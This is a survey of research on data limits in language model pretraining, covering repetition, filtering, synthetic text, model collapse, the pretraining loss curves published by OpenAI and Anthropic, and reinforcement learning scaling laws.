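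Using the same settings for both kinds of model may have put the ordinary ones at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on that model's true loss, so these two results are best treated as equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models with dropout and weight decay can match or beat diffusion models.

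Hiding tokens still has some separate benefit. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models with strong weight decay on both the original text and copies with tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though each training step takes more computation.

### Where the laws disagree

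Studies disagree most clearly on whether to spend extra compute on more passes or on a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes, the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues advised in 2023. They trace the earlier advice to constants taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. With those constants, the formula explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, compared with 99% after the constants were refitted. The refitted formula barely discounted the value of extra parameters, which reversed the advice. This is a strong objection to the fitted formula, but it doesn't overturn the direct test on 25 billion unique tokens, in which the smaller model performed better. Lovelace and colleagues' own tests used at most 500 million unique tokens.

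The papers also disagree on whether repetition does harm or merely stops helping, partly because they measure different things. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end of training, so a run that goes on too long makes repetition look worse. Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss at any point in the run, so extra passes can't hurt in their formula. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, which makes the loss less likely to rise, and their formula never gives a repeated token a negative value.

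A third conflict concerns models trained on a lot of text for their size. Qin and colleagues find that such models gain less from repeated tokens. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that repeated text stays useful to them for longer, losing much of its value after four or five epochs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, but only after 10 to 12 with 300. The paper counts repeats in that ratio and Qin and colleagues don't, but converting between the two measures doesn't remove the conflict. The paper also reports that a formula with an added penalty fits its runs, while the type of formula Qin and colleagues use can't fit the runs with heavy repetition.

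All the experiments were small by current standards. The last column compares the amount of unique text each one used with the roughly 30 trillion tokens that several developers reported for their 2026 models.

| Study | Largest model | Most unique tokens | 30 trillion is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 178 billion | 170 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion | 1,000 times |
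| Ni and colleagues (Python test) | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | 3,000 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues (runs used for fitting) | 1 billion | 6 billion | 5,000 times |
| Kim and colleagues (training from scratch) | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 19,000 times |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 75,000 times |

Even the largest of these models has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Many of the runs also used very little text for the size of the model. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens, or one token for every seven parameters, whereas recent open models have been trained on hundreds of tokens per active parameter.

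Extrapolating this far is unreliable. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula predicts the lowest loss at about ten epochs, but their four-constant formula predicts it at about three. Both formulas explain at least 95% of the variation among the repeated runs they were fitted to, but no model in those runs had more than about 500 million parameters.

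## Filtered and machine-written text

Repeating text during training helps when the supply is limited, but each pass improves the model less than the one before. Developers can also improve a training set without new human writing by filtering out text a model would learn little from, or by using a model to generate more.

### Six years of better datasets

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much of the improvement in language models between 2019 and 2025 came from better datasets. For each year, they took a published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had voted up. The 2025 dataset came from a far larger crawl of the web, and its makers had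 trained a program to pick out text that improves models.

Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency (the same score with a twelfth of the compute), while better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent.

A run of 10^19 operations at 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 dataset was big enough. Most of the 12-fold gain therefore probably came from better text rather than more text.

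Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Its main value may have been to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. A test on small runs can't measure that, and Patel and Han's largest runs used about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Small models also have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful selection may help them more than it helps large ones.

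### Choosing examples to beat a power law

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) made the strongest theoretical case for data selection, based on work in image recognition. It argued that error falls slowly with more data because most new examples repeat information from earlier ones.

Suppose a program has to learn a substance's melting point, somewhere between 0°C and 100°C, from samples labelled "solid" or "liquid" at random temperatures. With D samples, the gap between the warmest solid and the coldest liquid averages about 200/D degrees, which is a power law. With 2,000 samples the gap is about 0.1°C, but a program trained on only the two samples at its edges would do as well as one trained on all 2,000.

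Sorscher and colleagues calculated that a simple one-layer network's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the share discarded rises as the collection grows. If that share is fixed, the error eventually goes back to following a power law. They also found it best to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce, because a network that hasn't learned the basics can't make use of exceptions. Experiments on three image collections showed signs of error falling faster than a power law.

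In practice, it is hard to tell which examples matter. Most of the ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues tried did poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example can't beat the power law when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range where the largest gains were expected.

Even perfect selection saves computation more than it saves data. Someone still has to collect 2,000 samples to find the two that matter.

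### What filters do to the learning curve

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and nine with text that a language model had rewritten. They used these datasets to train more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

Changing a network's design mostly moves its learning curve up or down, but changing the training text also altered the slope. Datasets with a larger exponent tended to have a larger multiplier, so they started worse but improved faster. The curves therefore often crossed, and the best dataset for small models was not always the best for large ones.

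Removing duplicates helped most. Deleting exact copies removed only 17% of the text, but the fitted curves imply that this cut the compute needed to reach a given loss about 100-fold. Keeping only pages ranked highly by their incoming links did not beat the unfiltered baseline. With as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B used, the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between filtered datasets, so the best ratio, which Chinchilla put at 20, also depends on the text.

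The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. One fitted curve has a floor of 0.05, which would mean an ideal model gives the correct token a probability of about 95% on average. That is implausible for ordinary text, and an error in the floor distorts any forecast that extends far beyond the measured runs.

### When rough text wins

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with plenty of compute has to repeat it more. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps in that situation. They trained models on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples, for as many epochs as improved the results. RefinedWeb, a widely used set of filters, kept 13% of the text, and the strictest filter kept 2.1%.

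With a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text. The researchers measured loss on cleaned web pages, educational pages and machine-written articles, so the test is unlikely to have favoured models trained on unfiltered text.

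Mohri and colleagues added junk documents, with their words shuffled, to ordinary training text, using up to eight times as much junk as ordinary text. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the junk than without it, except in the most extreme mixture. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the grammar, but a model can still learn from it that "France" and "Paris" are related. False statements that look reliable would be more harmful, but a brief check of Common Crawl found few that contradicted the answers to exam questions.

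The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly as the dataset grows. A model with a billion parameters needed about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. For a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project about 10^30 operations, or 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. That collection is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample they tested.

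This explains why other studies still favour strict filters. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German, cites an experiment in which up to ten epochs on strictly filtered text beat one pass over ten times as much unfiltered text. The two runs used similar compute, whereas Mohri and colleagues increased compute until it stopped helping. Some developers choose repetition. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models whose training began with four epochs on 570 billion high-quality tokens.

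Developers can also label lower-rated text instead of discarding it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that models trained only on the best-rated text got worse beyond about 10^21 operations. Models also trained on lower-rated text, with a label giving its quality, did better throughout, and their lead grew with compute.

A filter acts like structure built into a model, because it reflects someone's judgment about what the model should learn from. As in the comparison between convolutional networks and vision transformers, that judgment helps most when the model has too little data or training to learn well without it.

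### Three ways to make text

Language models can produce training text in several ways:

- **Rephrasing.** A model rewrites an existing document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the original. Rephrased web pages made up about 6.5 trillion of Trinity Large's synthetic tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).
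- **Writing from scratch.** A model gets only a topic or an outline and writes something new, such as a textbook chapter. The facts come from the model's own parameters, including any it has wrong.
- **Writing and checking.** A model makes many attempts at a problem, and a separate test, such as running the program it wrote, decides which to keep.

### How much synthetic text helps

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rephrased text and generated textbooks with ordinary web text, using more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. On large datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%, while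 the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

Their web text was unfiltered, which makes it a weak baseline. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used stronger baselines in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They rewrote well-rated web pages in different formats, mixed the rewritten text in equal parts with well-rated pages, and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 12 tests.

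| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Well-rated web pages, not rewritten | 11.82 |
| Half rewritten as summaries | 13.01 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Best existing web dataset, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Every format in the table improved on the original pages, but simply restating the pages helped less than switching to a better-filtered web dataset. The formats that did best also resemble some of the tests, which include mathematics problems and questions about tables.

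Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using models larger than a billion parameters to write training text, and Kang and colleagues found none beyond 8 billion. When generators with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters wrote training text for a model with 2.9 billion, that model scored 15.97, 14.75, 16.40 and 15.72 respectively. Such comparisons are noisy, so differences of a point may be due to chance.

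Neither study limited the amount of human text, so neither tested what happens when it runs short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used only 200 million tokens of human text and had another model rephrase each document up to 32 times. With the best settings, rephrasing lowered loss on new web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much human text. The gain had nearly stopped growing by 32 versions. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the gain to the equivalent of 1.64 times as much human text, and inserting explanations between the parts of a document raised it to 1.80 times.

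Qin and colleagues measured how the value of paraphrases changes with scale. The table shows the most that unlimited paraphrasing or repetition could add, as a multiple of the original text. It uses their fitted constants for models with 20 unique tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Unique tokens | Added by paraphrasing | Added by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 18 times | 11 times |
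| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.7 times | 4 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 billion | 0.03 times | 1.5 times |

These figures can be reconciled with Kim and colleagues' finding that a model five times as large gained more from synthetic text, because that study kept the amount of human text fixed, while in the table it grows with the model. In Qin and colleagues' formula, too, a larger model gains slightly more if the text stays the same. Having plenty of original text makes paraphrases less valuable.

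If that holds at the scale of trillions of tokens, rephrasing would hardly lower the loss on ordinary text. Developers may still have good reason to use it, because they care more about test results, which a question-and-answer format can improve without making a model much better at predicting web pages. Qin and colleagues' result may also depend on the generator, because one small model wrote all their paraphrases.

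### Model collapse

The main fear about synthetic text is that models trained on one another's output will get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare events disappear from the output first, and eventually little variety is left.

Sampling alone can eliminate rare words when each model learns only from the previous model's text. Suppose a text has 1,000 words and a model learns the frequency of each word perfectly. The model writes a new text by drawing 1,000 words at random according to those frequencies, a second model learns from that text alone, and so on. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of being missing from the second text (0.999^1000), and no later model can recover it.

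| Times the word occurs in the original | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

If the process continues long enough, only one word remains. Real models add errors of their own, which can speed this up.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, and trained the next model on that. Perplexity on real articles rose over the generations. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

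In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of language models on short children's stories. When the stories each model generated replaced the previous dataset, loss rose every time. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell.

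In the 1,000-word example, the original text remains in the collection, so a rare word can reappear in later rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models. Every round adds as much error as the first if each round replaces the data, but if the data accumulates, round i adds only 1/i² as much, because the new material is a shrinking share of the total. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first round's.

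| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets | Add to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

With accumulation, the total never exceeds 1.64. The middle column shows that more data does not prevent collapse if none of it is real.

This is a good reply to the prediction that models will become useless, but it doesn't show that adding synthetic text is harmless. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data.

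*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues' results limit how far this applies in practice. After one round of training, they saw no such harm from rephrased text, but textbooks written from scratch did raise the loss, much as the theory predicts. They did not test repeated rounds of training.

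### Where the added information comes from

Avoiding collapse is a low bar, since synthetic text is useful only if it teaches a model something. An old theorem, the data processing inequality, seems to rule this out. If X is the world, D is the human text about it and Z is text made from D alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Random choices make Z more varied but not more informative about X. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) therefore argues that synthetic text helps only when something outside this closed loop shapes it.

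In many experiments, the model that writes the text is a source of outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues limited the model they trained to 200 million tokens of human text, but Llama 3.1 8B, which rephrased that text, had learned from vastly more. Some of the 1.80-fold gain may therefore come from what Llama already knew. They reply that larger models gained more, even though they had less to learn from Llama. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at recalling facts after training on its own rephrasings. A developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to rephrase its text, so evidence from models trained on their own rephrasings matters most.

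A checker can also supply information. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, and a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 270 correct solutions and 70 wrong ones, so 79% of the new training text is correct, compared with 30% of the attempts. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of signal. It works best where answers are easy to test, as in mathematics and programming, and it can't select a solution that the model never produces.

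The theorem also ignores limits on computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power, even when it adds none in the classical sense. For example, a text that says Mrs Okafor turned 40 in 1998 implies that she was born in 1958. A network trained to predict the next word may never make that inference, but it can learn the year from a rewritten version that states it. Rewriting the text could not reveal her birthplace, because the original does not imply it.

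## Whether pretraining is still improving: loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Repetition, filtering and synthetic text all lower the loss of small models in published experiments. It is harder to tell whether the largest models are still improving, because the companies that build them rarely publish their loss. OpenAI in November 2026 and Anthropic in December each released a curve of their models' pretraining loss over several years. Loss falls on both curves, though most of OpenAI's recent improvement came in 2026.

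### The case that pretraining was ending

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped build AlexNet, made the best-known case that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. He named three possible successors: agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers. A month earlier, he had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

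GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was then OpenAI's largest model. By OpenAI's own figures, it solved 36.7% of the problems in a contest for secondary-school students, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a far cheaper model with extensive reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months. Many people took the model as confirmation that pretraining had stopped working, but it showed only that a larger pretrained model was poor value at the time.

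Some people still believe that scaling has limits. The November 2026 report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, says that scaling is reaching them.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence this process creates. The post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had never published these scores before, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen,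 Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure.

The test set is a fixed collection of held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. The table gives the approximate losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

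| Point on the curve | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences add up over a passage. Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 per token. Over a 20-token line of code, that adds up to 3, so the later model gives the actual line about 20 times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

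Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as long-awaited evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works, and says that pretraining had merely become boring next to reinforcement learning. The curve complicates this reading because, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased internal model.

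The pretraining loss of OpenAI's main models had therefore barely changed by the end of 2025, but it could still fall. GPT-4.5 was an exception even then. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

Loss can also stay flat while pretraining improves. If OpenAI was making its models smaller and cheaper to run during those years, keeping the loss steady would have required better methods or more training text. The company has not published the models' sizes, so outsiders can't check whether they shrank.

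### How sharp the change was

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the 13 models on OpenAI's chart. It left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year on the first line and 0.156 per year on the second, about seven times as fast.

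The figure of seven is less certain than the change of direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is uncertain partly because a straight line fits the early years badly. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first line falls over its whole length, and then nearly levelled off. A fit that began with GPT-4 would probably give a flatter first line and a larger ratio. The second line is also uncertain because it covers less than a year of releases.

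### Whether the fall could be an artefact

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, but the small size alone is unlikely to have produced the fall. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the set contains 10,000 independent tokens. The standard error of the average loss is then 2/√10,000 = 0.02, compared with a fall of 0.15. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which makes the true error larger. But every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss, and its effect partly cancels when the losses are subtracted.

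Changes in how models divide text into tokens could also distort the comparison. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a file into 300 tokens and the new one cuts it into 280. GPT-4's average loss of 0.91 per token gives a total of 273 for the file. A newer model that predicted the file equally well would have the same total, but its average would be 273/280 = 0.975, so it would look worse. This error could have hidden progress in 2024. It could explain a fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

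The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more serious doubt, that recent models may have improved more on this test than in general, because the test set is code and they train with more emphasis on code. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 publicly available reasoning models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to how well loss tracked ability.

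That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. None of the 19 models came from OpenAI's closed series, and one company could still have shifted sharply towards code in one year even if the correlation holds across many models. Publishing the same 13 models' losses on recent web text would settle the question.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of language models' scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports that, on METR's reading of the curve, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

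This is the best evidence that only one company's pretraining plateaued. Anthropic's pretraining was still improving when Sutskever and others said the method was reaching its limits.

The two sets of numbers can't show which company has the better base model, because each company used its own test data and tokenizer. Code is full of brackets, indentation and repeated names that are easy to predict, so its loss per token tends to be lower than ordinary prose's. Chinchilla's predicted loss on general text was about 1.95, roughly twice GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's code, but this does not mean that Chinchilla was half as good. The slopes are also hard to compare, because a fall of 0.1 is a larger achievement on a test where less of the loss is reducible.

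### What might have caused the fall

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks that public information explains most of the jump. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also use computing power that had since become available. GPT-6.2 followed Spud by about five or six months, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time to increase scale again. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

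Anthropic's curve fits this account well because it bends less than OpenAI's, as expected for a company that had kept improving and had no backlog to clear. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain. Something both companies share, such as more computing power or better research tools, may have contributed.

The share of the fall that extra computing power could explain depends on the irreducible loss, or floor. The table assumes that OpenAI changed nothing after GPT-4 except to enlarge the model and the training text by the same factor, and that both reducible terms shrink with an exponent of 0.35, close to the refitted Chinchilla values. It shows how much growth would be needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

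| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, before and after | Growth in model and text, each | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.36 | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 → 0.26 | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 6.6 times | 44 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 → 0.11 | 12 times | 140 times |

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's difficulties. Exponents from general text also may not hold for code. Even so, the range shows that the curve reveals little about its causes. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that leading models' training compute was growing four- to fivefold per year, or more than 100-fold over three and a half years. Under most of these assumptions, extra compute could therefore account for the whole fall without any improvement in methods. With a high floor, better methods or better data would probably have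 had to contribute.

More text alone is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Under the two versions of the Chinchilla formula, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens of equally good text would lower the loss on general text by only 0.02 to 0.05. Better-chosen text is a more plausible cause, since it produced most of the measured gains in small models between 2019 and 2025. Raschka suggests that future gains may come from work as mundane as deciding how much code to include. He would also like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That axis now shows only dates, so readers can't separate the effects of extra compute, better methods and extra text.

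The most discussed explanation is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads another METR report as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research. If the yearly fall in loss were proportional to that pace, a doubling would have raised it from 0.022 to 0.044, far short of 0.156. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because the research behind the first models after the break began when AI agents were weaker.

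AI could help more with pretraining research from here on. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and he expects AI to contribute to them, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

On the public evidence, the most likely main cause of the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss is a backlog of research combined with more compute. This explains both the long plateau and the fall, while help from AI explains only the fall. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out a large contribution from better data.

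### What pretraining loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. Lorica gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. The leading models have recently gained 16.6 points per year on the index, so the difference is equivalent to about 16 months of progress.

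Base-model loss doesn't reflect such a gain because developers measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten. Reinforcement learning rewards the successful attempts, so the model becomes more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to them. It may end up solving the problem nine times out of ten, with no change in the base model's loss. Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering doesn't lower perplexity either, as Pachocki points out in his post, although it helps greatly with hard problems.

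Progress in loss and in ability has changed pace at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. This was in the middle of the plateau in loss on OpenAI's own chart. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both speedups. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the first one.

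In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own shows a matching change in trend. Techkoll describes a possible explanation in a METR research note of 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and progress in that skill can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI made most of its progress that way in 2024 and 2025 and then shifted towards better pretraining, the overall score could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

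An artefact in the loss measurements would also explain why the indexes show no break. Models with a loss of about 0.76 have produced a series of mathematical results, which is evidence that the improvement was real, although those models had also gone through reinforcement learning.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. He took 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year. The best publicly available models gained 13.3 points per year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss.

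Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this half. The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including synthetic training text that resembles exam questions, which may raise test scores without improving predictions of ordinary text. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, the result agrees with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3. It also agrees with Kaplan, who according to Techkoll writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability and almost no change in loss.

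### Whether reinforcement learning follows a law of its own

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) made the largest public attempt to find such a law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They trained language models mainly on mathematics problems and measured the share of held-out problems that the models solved. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

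R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is a ceiling, and C is the compute used. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of R0 = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and M = 10,000 processor-hours, the success rate would be 40% after 10,000 processor-hours, 52% after 40,000 and 58% after 160,000.

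Well past the halfway point, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), so the law resembles the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000 processor-hours. Some design choices changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, while others, including model size, changed the ceiling. A better pretrained model can therefore gain more from the same kind of reinforcement learning.

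The evidence is narrower than for pretraining. The held-out problems resembled the training problems, so the curve doesn't show how far skill in mathematics carries over to other fields, such as legal work. The runs were also much smaller than those of the leading companies in 2026.

Reinforcement learning needs different data from pretraining because the model generates its own attempts. The developer has to supply problems and a reliable way to check the answers. Very few problems can be enough to bring out abilities a model already has. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as training on 1,200 problems. But most of that gain came from giving answers in the expected format, and the model had already been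 trained heavily on mathematics.

Teaching something new takes more, because each attempt carries little information. In pretraining, a model receives a correction at every token. If a developer checks only the final answer, the model learns whether thousands of tokens of reasoning succeeded, which is one bit at most. The amount depends on the success rate p:

information = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

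An attempt at a problem yields one bit of information if the model solves that problem half the time, only 0.08 bits if it solves it 1% or 99% of the time, and nothing if it always or never solves it. Problems therefore become less useful as the model gets better at them, and the developer has to find harder ones that the model can still sometimes solve. Programs can generate and check many such problems in mathematics and software. In medicine or law, where a reliable check often takes an expert's time, good problems may run short well before text does.
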